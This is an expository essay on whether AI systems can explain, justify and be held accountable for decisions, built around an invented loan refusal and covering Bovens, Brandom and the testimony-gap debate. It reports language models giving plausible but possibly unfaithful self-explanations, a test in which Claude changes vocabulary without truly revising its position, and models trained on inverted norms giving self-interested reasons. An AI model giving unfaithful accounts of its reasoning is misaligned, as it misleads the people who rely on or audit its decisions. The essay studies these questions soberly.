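# Can AI systems be held to norms of justification? Reason-giving, explanation and accountability

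## Explaining, justifying and answering for a decision

Norms of justification are the standards people apply when they ask one another for reasons. Someone who makes a claim or a decision should be able to say what supports it, answer objections, and revise or withdraw it if the support fails. Philosophers have studied these norms since Plato. People now ask for reasons when machines are involved too, because lenders, employers, hospitals and courts act on the output of software, and the people affected want to know why. Computer scientists have responded with explainable AI, a field that develops methods for showing how a model arrived at its output. It is less clear whether those methods give people what they want, since someone who asks "why" may be asking for any of several things.

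In an invented example, a woman applies for a loan. The lender's model, a program that calculates a risk score from the facts on her form, gives her a 50. The lender refuses everyone who scores above 30, so its system sends her a refusal. Her low income and a recent missed payment raised her score the most.

She could ask what produced the score. The answer is an *explanation*, an account of how or why a decision came about. Her income and the missed payment pushed the score above 30, which led to the refusal. That account doesn't show whether the lender treated her properly. For that she needs a *justification*, the reasons someone offers to show that a decision was right or permissible. The lender might argue that people who have just missed a payment default more often, and that it applies the same limit to everybody. She might reply that a failed bank transfer caused the missed payment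 and that one slip should not count for so much. The two sides then agree about how the score was produced but disagree about whether it was a good reason to refuse her.

The applicant could also ask who has to answer to her. A lender may have a full explanation and a decent justification for its decision without disclosing either. *Accountability* is a relation in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a *forum* that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. The forum is whoever has a claim to the account, such as a court, a regulator, a parliament or the applicant herself. *Answerability* is a weaker requirement that means being open to a legitimate demand for one's justifying reasons, whether or not blame follows.

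The three questions can have quite different answers. Suppose the model had raised her score because of the street she lives on. The lender could explain the refusal perfectly, but the explanation would give her more grounds for complaint. Or suppose nobody can interpret the model, but the lender has years of repayment records and tests showing that it treats different groups of borrowers alike. The lender could then begin to justify the decision, though it could hardly explain it.

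### Accountability as a sequence of steps

Writers on AI most often borrow their account of accountability from Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), an article about the institutions of the European Union. Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, thought that people had come to use the word for every kind of good intention, so he went back to its roots in bookkeeping. In 1085 William I made the property holders of England render a count of what they possessed, and royal agents listed the results in the Domesday Books. Authorities now render accounts to citizens instead, but the structure is still the same, with two parties and a series of things that must be able to happen between them.

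| Element of accountability | In the loan case |
|---|---|
| An actor faces a forum | The lender faces a court, a regulator or the applicant |
| The actor has an obligation to come forward | A law, a contract or the lender's own complaints procedure requires a reply |
| The actor explains its conduct | The lender reports that a low income and a missed payment took the score to 50, over the limit of 30 |
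| The actor justifies its conduct | The lender argues that these are sound and fair grounds for refusing |
| The forum can put questions | The applicant asks why one missed payment weighs so much |
| The forum can pass judgement | A regulator finds the limit of 30 reasonable, or does not |
| The actor may face consequences | The lender reverses the refusal, pays compensation or pays a fine |

Explaining and justifying are separate tasks, although Bovens lists them as a single element. An explanation of the score does not justify it. The explanation can make the later steps easier, since a regulator who knows what affected the score can ask more precise questions, but it cannot oblige anyone to reply or give anyone the power to judge. Bovens makes a similar point about transparency. Open records give a forum information to use, but publishing them does not itself involve scrutiny by any particular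 forum.

Scholars have disputed whether possible consequences belong in the definition of accountability. Bovens includes them because without them the actor is only supplying information, without committing itself to anything. He avoids the word "sanctions" because it would exclude ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but still get wrongs put right. The forum need not impose the consequences itself; an audit office can expose waste and leave parliament to act on it. A telephone line on which a clerk reads the applicant the two factors and ends the call would fail this test, because she would get an explanation but the call could have no consequences for the lender.

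The actor can be hard to identify. A software firm, the agency that supplied the payment record, the analysts who chose 30 as the limit, and a manager who approved all of it may each have contributed to the refusal. This is the problem of many hands, and Bovens describes four ways for a forum to deal with it. The forum can treat the organisation itself as the actor, start with the person at the top, pick any member to stand for the whole, or judge each individual by his or her own contribution. Courts and regulators often take the first approach because they then don't have to find the official responsible. Naming "the lender" as the actor in the loan case takes the same approach.

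Two further things have to be settled before anyone can give an account, and one is the standard for judging the conduct. In *Accountability in artificial intelligence*, Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi (2023) build on Bovens and ask of any accountability relation who answers, to whom, about what, by what standard, through what procedure and with what result. Lechterman (2021) argues in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* that accountability serves mainly to check whether conduct complies with principles people have already settled, and cannot ultimately determine which principles they should adopt. Even the best complaints procedure, for example, cannot establish whether one missed payment should be enough to reject an application.

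Accountability also depends on the forum, meaning the people to whom the account is given. Lechterman cites the World Bank, which political scientists have found highly accountable to the governments that authorise it and hardly at all to the people its decisions affect. Similarly, a lender's risk department may give the directors a detailed report every month on how its model performs, while applicants have nobody to contact about a decision.

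### The loan officer's reasons

Justifying an action is easy to confuse with explaining it, because a justification consists of reasons and an explanation often gives reasons too. Philosophers of action distinguish normative, motivating and explanatory reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates them with Othello, who kills Desdemona in the false belief that she has betrayed him. The same distinctions apply to a loan officer's decision.

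Suppose the lender has a loan officer decide instead of the model. She refuses an applicant because she read in his file that he missed a payment last month. In fact he paid on time, but a clerk typed the wrong date.

A *normative reason* is a fact that counts in favour of an action. The supposed missed payment gives the officer no normative reason to refuse the applicant, because he didn't miss a payment. Her *motivating reason* is the consideration she acted on, that he had missed a payment. It is false, so some philosophers would call it merely an apparent reason, but it is what she had in mind and what she would tell her manager. An *explanatory reason* accounts for what she did. Her belief that he had missed a payment is one, and the clerk's earlier typing error is another. If the applicant learns of the typing error, he will fully understand why he was refused, but he still won't have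 been given a reason that supports the refusal.

In a variant of the case, the applicant did miss the payment, which counts in favour of refusing him, but the officer turns him down because she hopes her brother will get his house cheaply. There is a normative reason for the refusal, but it played no part in her decision. If she writes "missed payment" on the form, she gives a reason that favours the decision and conceals the reason she made it. Normative reasons can also conflict. A missed payment may favour refusal while ten years of punctual repayment may favour lending, and what the officer ought to do depends on whether one outweighs the other.

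The explanatory reasons for the scoring model's output are easy to identify, since the low income and the missed payment raised the score. Normative reasons raise no special difficulty either, because whether a missed payment favours refusal is a question about lending, and the answer does not depend on who or what calculates the score. Motivating reasons are harder to place, because they seem to require someone who regards the missed payment as counting against the loan.

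Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, loosen the notion of a reason so that it can apply to AI systems. On their functional account, a system's motivating reasons are the pieces of information that play a certain role in determining its output, and the system need not be aware of them. The missed payment would then count as the model's reason. Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, replies that a reason explanation shows a decision in a favourable light from the decider's own perspective. He argues that this assumes a decider with recognisable concerns and beliefs, which black-box models lack. If reasons are instead causes or dispositions, he finds it unclear how such a model's internal states could ground the attitude of taking something to count in favour of a decision. He also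 fears that users who hear about a model's "reasons" will rely on it too much. In a later paper, *The Reasons of AI Systems*, Schmidt, Baum and colleagues defend the talk of reasons, starting from the premise that people use these systems because they work so well.

This matters less to the applicant than it seems. If the functional view is right, she learns that the missed payment was the model's reason, but she still has to ask whether it was a good reason.

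Several researchers have argued that humans are no less opaque than algorithms, and that because we accept a simplified, reason-giving story from a human official, we should accept the same for an algorithm. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* denies that the two are equally opaque. One difference certainly appears after the decision. An officer who tells an applicant that a missed payment was decisive puts herself under some pressure to treat the next applicant the same way, and a colleague can remind her of what she said. The scoring model comes under no such pressure when a letter lists the two factors.

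### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

An explanation can sound excellent and still be false. Jacovi and Goldberg, in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), give the usual definitions. *Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the output, and *plausibility* is how convincing the explanation is to people. In the loan case, a letter that lists income and the missed payment is both faithful and plausible. If the applicant's street had determined the score, the same letter would be just as plausible but unfaithful. A printout of every weight in a large model would be faithful but of no use to her.

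Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an account of how the model reached it. If the judge mistakes a plausible but unfaithful account for the real one, that may be the worst case, because it has legal consequences. Faithfulness is not a kind of justification, however. A faithful explanation may reveal that the prediction rests on a disgraceful ground, and its merit is then that somebody can object.

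The distinction applies differently to different machines. The lender's scoring model outputs only a number, so any "reasons" come from outside it. If the formula is simple, an analyst can read them off it. Otherwise, the analyst applies a *post hoc* method, a separate procedure run after the decision, to estimate how much each factor contributed. A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, will also produce reasons itself. If asked why it would refuse the loan, it writes a fluent paragraph about income and missed payments, generated in the same way as the answer.

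Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024), argue that such self-explanations are plausible by default, and that their plausibility is not evidence of faithfulness. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that the same model, given the same input twice, can produce different answers and different explanations of them. Self-explanations can still be informative. In the experiments of *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), they helped other models predict what the explaining model would do. Nobody can observe a language model's decision process directly and compare it with the explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that researchers have to measure faithfulness through proxies, which rest on different assumptions and may capture different things.

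### What it means to hold a machine to a norm

Some writers treat accountability as a quality of the people who design and use AI, while others treat it as a quality of the systems themselves. Lechterman observes that they often talk past each other because they seldom say which they mean. The confusion arises partly because "holding a machine to a norm" can mean at least three things.

Holding an AI system to a norm can mean assessing its output by that norm. A bathroom scale that reads five kilos too heavy is wrong, and we can say so without blaming the scale. An auditor makes the same kind of assessment when she checks whether the applicants the lender's model scored above 30 really were bad risks, or whether a chatbot's stated grounds contradict one another.

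Holding an AI system to a norm can mean designing it to meet the norm. If a lender decides that addresses must not affect scores, its engineers keep addresses out of the data and test for anything that stands in for them. The norm here binds the engineers, who have to fix the model if it violates the norm.

Holding an AI system to norms of justification can also mean treating the system itself as the party that owes an answer. The applicant would then address the complaint to the model, and the model would have a duty to reply. This is the contentious sense, and evidence for the other two does not establish it.

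In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) trained versions of three openly available language models on rules of thumb about fairness and cheating, which an earlier project had drawn from online communities such as Reddit. They trained other versions on inverted forms of the same rules. All the models then faced dilemmas, such as one in which an assistant discovers a secret that its user is keeping from a partner. The original models had appealed to safety to justify their choices, but those trained on the inverted rules shifted towards self-interested reasons. An instruction placed before the conversation could override this shift or cause it.

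The researchers call the model a "proxy actor" in Bovens's scheme, and they say explicitly that they use the term for auditing and make no claim about moral agency. An auditor assesses the model's stated grounds against a norm and traces them back to choices about training. The people who made those choices are the ones who can be asked to defend them.

A stronger claim is that the machine itself can be accountable. Lechterman attributes it to the philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, who hold that an AI system lacks the mental states that responsibility requires but can still be accountable for wrongdoing, since people can sanction it by modifying or deleting it. Deletion is something like a consequence in Bovens's sequence, but it does not supply an actor that explains and justifies itself. Deleting the lender's scoring model would leave the applicant with no more of an answer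 than she had. A language model complicates matters because it can respond to her questions with reasons. The main positions begin to diverge over whether that amounts to answering her.

### Four positions

- Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, hold that a machine's output can justify a belief or an action only where one or more people accept responsibility for it, because to assert something, as the philosopher Robert Brandom argues, is to take on a duty to defend it.
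- Others, Floridi and Sanders among them, hold that a machine can itself be open to demands for justification, or to correction when it falls short, even if nobody could sensibly blame it.
- Baum and colleagues want a human decision-maker to bear responsibility for what an institution does with a machine's recommendation, and argue that in many cases she can do so only if she has an explanation of it, ideally one that gives reasons.
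- Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, argue that what matters to people like the loan applicant is a right to a justification, which human beings can supply even for a model that nobody is able to explain.

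## The case that machines cannot give reasons

Suppose the lender replaces its refusal letters with a chatbot. The applicant asks why she cannot have the loan, and the chatbot answers that people who have just missed a payment default more often. If a loan officer had written that sentence, the applicant would have a reason in front of her, perhaps a poor one. Sparrow and Flenady, two philosophers at Monash University, think that the chatbot has not yet given her a reason at all. Their argument has two premises and two conclusions:

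1. To assert something is to act, and whoever does it becomes responsible for defending the claim.
2. Nobody can hold a machine responsible for what it does.
3. So a machine cannot assert anything, and therefore cannot testify.
4. So its outputs are not in themselves reasons to believe or do anything. They can justify a belief or an action only once a person accepts responsibility for them.

Premise 2 is widely accepted in AI ethics. Most philosophers agree that machines are not moral agents, though they disagree about why. Many also worry about a "responsibility gap", which arises when a learning system does harm that no designer or operator could have foreseen, because blaming the designer or operator seems unfair and blaming the machine makes no sense.

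Sparrow and Flenady argue that anyone who accepts this has also accepted a *testimony gap*. Either a person testifies on the machine's behalf or its output is worthless as evidence, and it may be unfair to make a person answer for output that she cannot check. Their example is autonomous weapons. Critics object to machines that decide whom to kill, but a machine that only "told" soldiers things, by printing lists of targets, would be just as troubling if the soldiers routinely attacked everyone on the lists.

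### Brandom on assertion

Premise 1 comes from Robert Brandom, whose main statement of the theory is *Making It Explicit* (1994). Brandom starts from inference to explain meaning, whereas many philosophers explain it by saying that thoughts and sentences picture the world. On his account, understanding a claim means knowing what follows from it, what would support it and what it rules out. Someone who says that a pipe is pure copper ought to agree that it conducts electricity and ought to deny that it is aluminium. If she does neither, she hasn't grasped what "copper" means, whatever she pictures when she uses the word.

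People can contradict themselves, but they ought not to, so making a claim places the speaker under obligations. She has to accept what follows from her claim and defend it if challenged, or else withdraw it. Brandom calls this a *commitment*. *Entitlement* is her standing to make the claim, which she has as long as she can support it. A loan officer who says that an applicant missed his March payment is committed to accepting that a payment was due in March, and the entry in her file entitles her to say that he missed it. If he produces a bank statement showing that the money arrived, she loses the entitlement and ought to withdraw the claim.

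Each person in a conversation keeps track of what the others have committed themselves to and whether they are entitled to it. Brandom calls this *scorekeeping*. Speakers can be committed to things they never thought of. An officer who says that she refuses everybody with a missed payment has committed herself to refusing her brother if he has missed one. Commitments also extend to action. Brandom imagines a two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire but makes no move to grab a favourite toy and run. The child has said the right words without understanding what they mean.

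Keeping score requires at least two parties who accept each other's judgment. Brandom gives the example of a man who believes he is good at chess. He has that status only if people whose chess he respects agree, and he ought to change his mind if they don't. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) applies this to language models and finds the relation one-sided, because people assess what a model writes but the model does not keep score on anyone.

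### The parrot

Brandom often discusses a parrot trained to squawk "That is red!" at red things, and it never gets it wrong. A person who says the same words is committed to the thing being coloured and not green, but the parrot is committed to nothing, and Brandom classes it as at most a measuring instrument.

A listener can rely on a parrot's squawk and a colleague's report in different ways. If she knows that the parrot reliably squawks at red things, she can infer from a squawk that something red is nearby. Her evidence is the fact that it squawked. But when a colleague in the next room calls out that the warning light is red, she can use what he said as a premise in her own reasoning. If someone questions it, she can refer them to him, because he took responsibility for defending it, which a parrot can't do.

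Sparrow and Flenady put the outputs of AI systems in the same class as the parrot's squawks. On their view, an output may match some state of affairs, but it does not describe it and has no conceptual content. One objection is that a language model, unlike a parrot, can write that red things are coloured and that they are not green. They reply that its mastery of the concept does not extend to action, since ChatGPT cannot stop when a light turns red and nobody can hold it responsible for failing to stop. The first point was already weak, because driverless cars do stop at red lights, and it has grown weaker as companies connect language models to software that acts on their output. The point about responsibility is premise 2 again, so the parrot illustrates the argument but gives no separate ground for believing it.

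### Following a rule and matching a pattern

In a 2026 exchange, *LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons* tries to supply a separate ground for denying that machines can give reasons. It places language models outside what the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars called the "logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say. Sellars held that to call something knowledge is to place it in that space. Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, defends the article's conclusion and extends it to speech acts.

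The central idea is Wittgenstein's distinction between following a rule and behaving as the rule would require. A river stays in its bed without obeying a rule. Sambrotta argues that a model's sentences may likewise match the inferences a competent speaker would draw, but that the match is a statistical regularity and no rule binds the model. Training on human feedback doesn't change this. Adults who correct a child for calling a cat a dog hold her responsible for putting right what she said, whereas engineers who adjust a model change which words it is likely to produce.

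One difficulty is that this difference seems to lie partly in the adults. On Brandom's theory, people's attitudes create commitments, so a community might turn models into speakers simply by holding them to their words. The sceptics' best answer is that recognition has to be mutual, so the model would also have to hold people to their words and treat them as entitled to challenge it. But Brandom's theory does not show that models cannot do this. Marchettoni (2025), in *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, uses the same theory to argue that an AI system can belong in that space if it can play the game of giving and asking for reasons. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, explore how well the theory fits the way language models work.

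Sambrotta considers what a chatbot's answers could be if they aren't assertions. They might be "proto-assertions", like the speech of a small child, or props in a game of make-believe in which users pretend that somebody is talking to them. Sambrotta prefers "degenerate speech acts", which have the outward form of assertions although nobody has undertaken the commitment that an assertion involves. The commentary rejects "proxy assertion", in which the machine speaks on someone's behalf, because in an ordinary chat with a language model there is no identifiable person or body behind the content.

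*No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (2026) allows that some AI outputs may work as proxy assertions when people suitably authorise or adopt them. In the loan case, the lender installed the chatbot to answer its applicants, so the applicant may have received an assertion made by the lender.

### Vouching for a machine

A person *vouches* for a machine by taking responsibility for the reliability of its output. Once a credit analyst vouches for the scoring model, "this applicant is a poor risk" becomes his claim, which others can rely on or challenge. Sparrow and Flenady think that people overlook the testimony gap because somebody has nearly always vouched for the machine already. A nurse reading a thermometer is trusting the people who made and tested it, though she feels that she is trusting the thermometer.

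This arrangement becomes a problem when someone disputes an output. The analyst can answer that "the machine said so", but this is only an exculpation, in a distinction between justification and exculpation that Sparrow and Flenady borrow from Brandom's colleague John McDowell. The answer may excuse the analyst for having believed the score, but it doesn't show that the score was right. To give a justification, he has to say why he relies on the model, for instance by producing earlier applicants' repayment records.

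Sparrow and Flenady do not require a person to explain how the model works. They allow that it may be enough for someone whose relevant peers recognise their record of sound judgement to have seen the machine work reliably over time. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, makes a similar argument about science. Koskinen holds that researchers cannot take proper responsibility for AI systems whose workings they cannot see, and Peters objects that she overlooks how opaque human beings are too.

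Even when a system has a good track record, Sparrow and Flenady want the people who rely on it to be able to judge what it is for. They discuss police who use a model's output to justify arresting members of a minority that has been overpoliced for years. Engineers can testify that the model works as intended, but whether its output justifies the arrests also depends on the history and purpose of policing, on which engineers have no special authority.

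*No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* adds that accepting responsibility for a claim by vouching for it does not supply grounds for it. A manager who signs every refusal without reading it is answerable for all of them but has given no applicant a reason. The paper proposes attaching a certificate to a system's firm public statements, setting out grounds that people can contest. It says the certificate does not supply the responsibility, so an applicant would still need someone to be answerable for the decision.

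People can also end up vouching for things they cannot check. An institution that wants to use a machine may simply decide who will answer for it, and Sparrow and Flenady think this can be as unjust as blaming someone for an accident she could not have prevented. Their companion paper about universities, *Cut the Bullshit* (Flenady and Sparrow, 2025), discusses the suggestion that students should take responsibility for the accuracy of what generative AI contributes to their work. But a student who needs a tutor in organic chemistry can seldom tell whether what the tutor says is correct.

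Sparrow and Flenady say that even a willing and competent voucher can only cover up the gap. When someone relies on a human witness, a challenge can be passed back to a person who can answer it. With a machine, the challenge stops at the voucher, who has nobody to pass it to. Sparrow and Flenady also compare a community's rules about which machines to trust with the common law, where later judges can always revise earlier decisions. The comparison is sound, but it proves less than they want. On Brandom's view every rule about whom to believe is open to revision, including the rules for believing doctors, so only the voucher's position sets machines apart.

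### Bodies and remorse

Sparrow and Flenady draw on Wittgenstein to argue that nobody can hold a machine responsible. To hold a person responsible, they argue, we must be able to conceive of that person feeling remorse and deserving punishment, and of feeling remorse ourselves if our accusation was unjust. On their account, we distinguish remorse from irritation at the consequences by a person's face and tone of voice, and a machine has nothing comparable. They doubt that anyone could make sense of remorse in a machine shaped like a filing cabinet, and hold that no amount of behaviour could establish that a machine was really suffering.

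They know that this is controversial, since much of modern philosophy follows Descartes in denying that mental states depend on having a particular sort of body. So they make the explanation optional. A reader can reject it and still accept the argument, provided that she agrees for some other reason that machines are not moral agents. Other routes do exist. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues from respect. Cooperative speakers care about getting things right for each other, which is a way of respecting each other, and we ought to respect those who respect us. We owe language models no such respect, so they cannot be cooperative partners in conversation. (Anyone who suspects that we do owe them respect could run the argument backwards.)

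But the choice of reason matters more than Sparrow and Flenady admit. A bank has no face and feels no remorse, yet courts and customers treat its statements as claims that it has to defend. If lacking a body were enough to prevent machines from making claims, banks could not make them either. Sparrow and Flenady could reply that a bank speaks through its employees, who do have faces. That seems right insofar as people answer for the bank, but it also means that a thing without a body can have commitments if people organise themselves around it in the right way. Sceptics then have to explain why a machine could never have commitments on similar terms.

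### Evidence without testimony

The weakest part of the argument as stated is the step from "a machine cannot testify" to "its output is no reason to believe anything". Smoke cannot testify, but it is an excellent reason to believe that there is a fire. Brandom lets the listener infer something from a parrot's squawk. Sparrow and Flenady themselves accept that a person may watch a machine, conclude that its outputs track something and form beliefs accordingly. They add that she is responsible for doing so, but she is also responsible for what she infers from smoke. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* takes an equally severe view of content, and still concludes that people can acquire true beliefs and even knowledge from what language models produce.

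The argument still supports a narrower conclusion. A machine's output can be evidence, like the reading on a gauge, but nobody can cite it as they would cite a colleague's word. This restriction matters little for the scoring model, because the lender can argue from its records of how often people with a score of 50 default.

The chatbot is harder to treat as a gauge than the parrot, which has one phrase that a listener can check against red things a hundred times. A chatbot may write a sentence about this applicant that it has never produced before. That sentence has no record, so someone must decide which earlier sentences are similar enough to count. Even if nine in ten of the chatbot's statements about lending are true, the applicant can't tell from that average whether the statement about her is true, so she needs someone who can defend that particular claim.

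Language models learn from text in which people made assertions. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) denies that this gives their output any second-hand standing as testimony, because a model inherits the products of testimony without the standing of a witness. The paper also predicts that models preserve the general patterns of a practice better than they preserve who said something, where it came from or what would count against it. A listener would need those details to trace a claim back to a person.

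*Saying More Than They Know* (2026) describes what can happen when a reader cannot trace where a claim came from. If the claim is worded more strongly than its support allows, readers may treat it as settled and reason from it. The error then spreads into conclusions for which nobody will hold the original speaker accountable.

### Moral blame and the duty to justify

"Responsible" may not mean the same thing in the two premises. Brandom's speaker is responsible for giving reasons when someone asks for them. Writers on AI ethics who agree that machines are not responsible usually mean that blaming or punishing them would be out of place. Someone can be responsible in the first sense without deserving blame. A man who tells someone the wrong time for a train because he misremembered it has done nothing immoral, but he ought to withdraw the claim when someone shows him the timetable. If a machine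 could have obligations of this kind without being open to blame, the conclusion would not follow.

Sparrow and Flenady answer that judging is a kind of acting, and that people evaluate judgements morally as they do other acts. People feel shame at missing an obvious detail, colleagues leave a careless speaker out of later discussions, and professional bodies punish malpractice. Shame and punishment seem to require a moral agent, but leaving a source out of later discussions does not, and people often do it to unreliable software. The argument needs the further premise that only someone open to moral blame can owe a justification. Brandom's theory shows that asserting and acting both bring responsibility, but not that the responsibility is moral in both cases.

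Defenders of machines would probably object here, though several of them first concede a good deal. Leighton grants in *Do LLMs Speak?* that language models respond to norms, but denies that they own those norms in the sense of treating their claims as commitments others can hold them to.

### One model under questioning

Muhammad (2026), in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, looked for that kind of ownership in a single conversation. In November 2025, Muhammad asked Claude Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic, whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. By Brandom's method of scoring, the reply contained four commitments: that adults should generally be free to choose their relationships, that AI companions give some lonely people "genuine comfort", that they also carry risks such as dependency, and that governments should therefore regulate them rather than ban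 them.

Muhammad then asked the model to reconsider using harsher terms, such as "manipulative targeting" and "commodification of intimacy". The model adopted the terms and called the concerns serious but kept its conclusion, pointing out that governments regulate social media without banning it. It did not explain how adults' free choice could still carry the same weight if companies were manipulating it. Muhammad reasonably concludes that the model changed its vocabulary but not its position.

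The last prompt stipulated that long-term studies had found that AI companions increase social withdrawal and worsen mental health. The model acknowledged the conflict with its earlier answer and wrote that prohibition "becomes more defensible" if the companions work like addictive substances. It never wrote that its claim about comfort had been false. Muhammad concludes that the model described what a revision would involve without fully making one.

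That verdict is harsh. Muhammad stipulated the finding for the test, so a conditional answer was sensible. The finding also doesn't strictly contradict the earlier claim, since something can comfort a person tonight and leave her lonelier after a year. As Muhammad acknowledges, this was one exchange with one model.

Muhammad also anticipates the objection that many people would have hedged in the same way, and replies that a person's lapse happens within a practice in which others can later remind her of what she said and make her correct it, whereas nothing binds the model to its earlier answers. Muhammad cites Brandom's view that no pattern of moves by one individual could make that individual a giver of reasons. If so, the model would have fallen short even if it had written "my earlier claim was false" and corrected everything that depended on it. Sambrotta accepts this consequence, holding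 that behaviour alone cannot show that a speaker belongs in the space of reasons. By the same standard, the model's hedging is weak evidence that it does not belong there. How it responds when someone later tries to hold it to its answer would be better evidence.

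## The case that machines can be held to standards of justification

The most modest case for holding machines to standards of justification starts from the point that people can judge an argument whoever or whatever produced it. Muhammad found a flaw in Claude's argument about AI companions without first settling whether Claude can assert anything. The same flaw could be found in a student's essay or an unsigned leaflet, and it would still be a flaw.

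According to the philosopher Trudy Govier, a good argument has premises that are reasonable to believe, are relevant to the conclusion, and together give enough reason to accept it. Suppose the lender's chatbot writes that the applicant missed a payment in March, that people who have just missed a payment default more often, and that the lender therefore cannot lend to her. If she has a bank statement showing that the money arrived, the first premise is false. If she did miss the payment, both premises are true and relevant, but they may not outweigh ten years of punctual repayment.

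*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) uses Govier's criteria to score how well language models defend whatever verdict they reach on a moral dilemma. The method does not require an agreed right answer, so defences that appeal to consequences or to duties can both score well.

Sparrow and Flenady could accept most of this, because finding a fault in an argument does not oblige anyone to repair it. The applicant may show that the chatbot's grounds are inadequate and still receive neither a loan nor a reply. Proponents of stronger versions of the case try to show that the machine is itself answerable.

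### What makes a machine's output mean something

Even the modest version assumes that the chatbot's sentences have meaning, since a meaningless premise cannot be true or relevant. Sparrow and Flenady deny that machine outputs have conceptual content. Cappelen and Dever (2021) defend the opposite view in *Making AI Intelligible*, using the example of Lucie, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because a system called SmartCredit gave her a credit score of 550.

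Lucie asks what makes that number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank shows her the network, with its roughly 150,000 weighted connections, and lets her watch it process the 100,000 numbers that represent her history. She learns nothing useful. With different training data, the same network could have become a program for guessing people's favourite films.

Cappelen and Dever are externalists, who hold that what people mean depends partly on their surroundings and history, and they extend this view to machines. Someone who cannot tell an elm from a beech still means elms by "elm", because of how she learned the word. Programmers trained the credit-scoring system SmartCredit on millions of old cases that human assessors had scored, adjusting it until its scores came close to theirs. On Cappelen and Dever's proposal, this history is part of why its output is about credit risk. They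 add that existing externalist theories are too specific to human speakers and must be made more general before they apply to machines.

The case may be easier to make for language models. *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024) considers whether the conventions of English fix the meaning of sentences produced by GPT-3, an early language model, as they do for ours. The paper also warns that AI systems may become so unlike us that no single theory covers both them and us.

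If any of this is right, the chatbot's premise about missed payments is true or false, and the applicant can dispute it. But something can produce a meaningful statement without being committed to it. For example, a road sign that gives the wrong distance to Leeds has meaningful content, but nobody expects the sign to defend it.

### Moral performance and moral competence

A chatbot could also produce a sound argument without having reasoned to its conclusion. Haas and colleagues, a group from Google DeepMind and several universities, addressed this problem for moral questions in a 2026 paper in *Nature*. The UAB Reporter (2026), the news service of one co-author's university, describes the paper as distinguishing *moral performance*, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from *moral competence*, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. *Anthropomorphism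 in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this adapts Noam Chomsky's distinction between a speaker's knowledge of a language and her use of it.

The difference matters to anyone who wants to correct a machine. If the chatbot refuses people because of their missed payments, showing it that a payment recorded as missed had arrived should change its decision. If it reproduces the kind of explanation lenders write, the same correction may change the explanation but not the refusal.

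Haas and colleagues call the difficulty of telling these cases apart the *facsimile problem*. A language model's design doesn't guarantee that the process behind a moral answer resembles the reasoning in the answer. The model's training data may have included the question and commentary on it. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes the worry much as the sceptics do, as imitation of the surface of moral reasoning without stable commitments.

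On a familiar dilemma, a system that reasons and one that recalls an answer will respond the same way, so a good answer cannot show which kind of system gave it. Haas and colleagues therefore call for adversarial tests, designed to make an imitation fail. Some would use cases that the model is unlikely to have met, such as one with artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. Others would change one detail at a time. Lying to one's spouse is usually acceptable if it protects a surprise party, so adding that detail should change a competent model's answer, while moving the lie from Monday to Tuesday should not. The wording should not matter either, yet models have given opposite answers to the same question when researchers asked for a short free reply instead of a choice from a list.

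Few evaluations have worked this way. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 papers and found that most tested whether models match human verdicts. In *Discerning What Matters*, by Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, models did better than people without philosophical training on the standard short moral stories. When the relevant facts were mixed with irrelevant ones, several models did worse than people at picking them out. A system that only imitates reasoning might well fail in this way, but so might a competent reasoner who is easily distracted.

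A later test produced results more favorable to the models. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026), researchers tested eight models using 1,000 cases. They asked for the morally relevant features, then altered details that should make no difference. The models often listed more or fewer features after the change, but the content of the lists stayed much the same. The paper notes that such tests are better at detecting failure than at certifying success. A model could list the right features every time and still ignore them when it decides.

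Joshua May does not believe current systems have moral competence, but he thinks future ones might. The facsimile problem is therefore a reason to demand better evidence, not proof that machines can only imitate.

### Brandom without minds

Brandom's theory starts from norms rather than mental states, so Arai and Tsugawa can apply it without first deciding whether a language model has intentions or is conscious. They find the norms in training on human feedback. People compare two of the model's responses and pick the better one, a second program learns to predict their choices, and engineers adjust the model so that this program scores its responses highly. Arai and Tsugawa treat a poor rating as a sanction, one way a community marks a move as incorrect. Sambrotta objected that such training only changes which words are likely. Arai and Tsugawa would answer that the same activity can be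 described both ways, as regular behaviour by people outside the practice and as right or wrong moves by its participants.

This is a fair reply to the comparison with a river that stays in its bed, because it shows that a statistical process can take part in a practice with norms. It is less clear whether the model is a participant or only the thing that participants adjust. Arai and Tsugawa grant that a model whose raters consistently marked down ethical answers would probably start giving unethical ones. A speaker in Brandom's sense could tell the raters they were wrong. Arai and Tsugawa also leave open whether language models are rational agents of the kind Brandom has in mind.

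### Companies as a precedent

Courts already hold companies responsible for what they do. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that suitably built AI systems could be held responsible in the same way.

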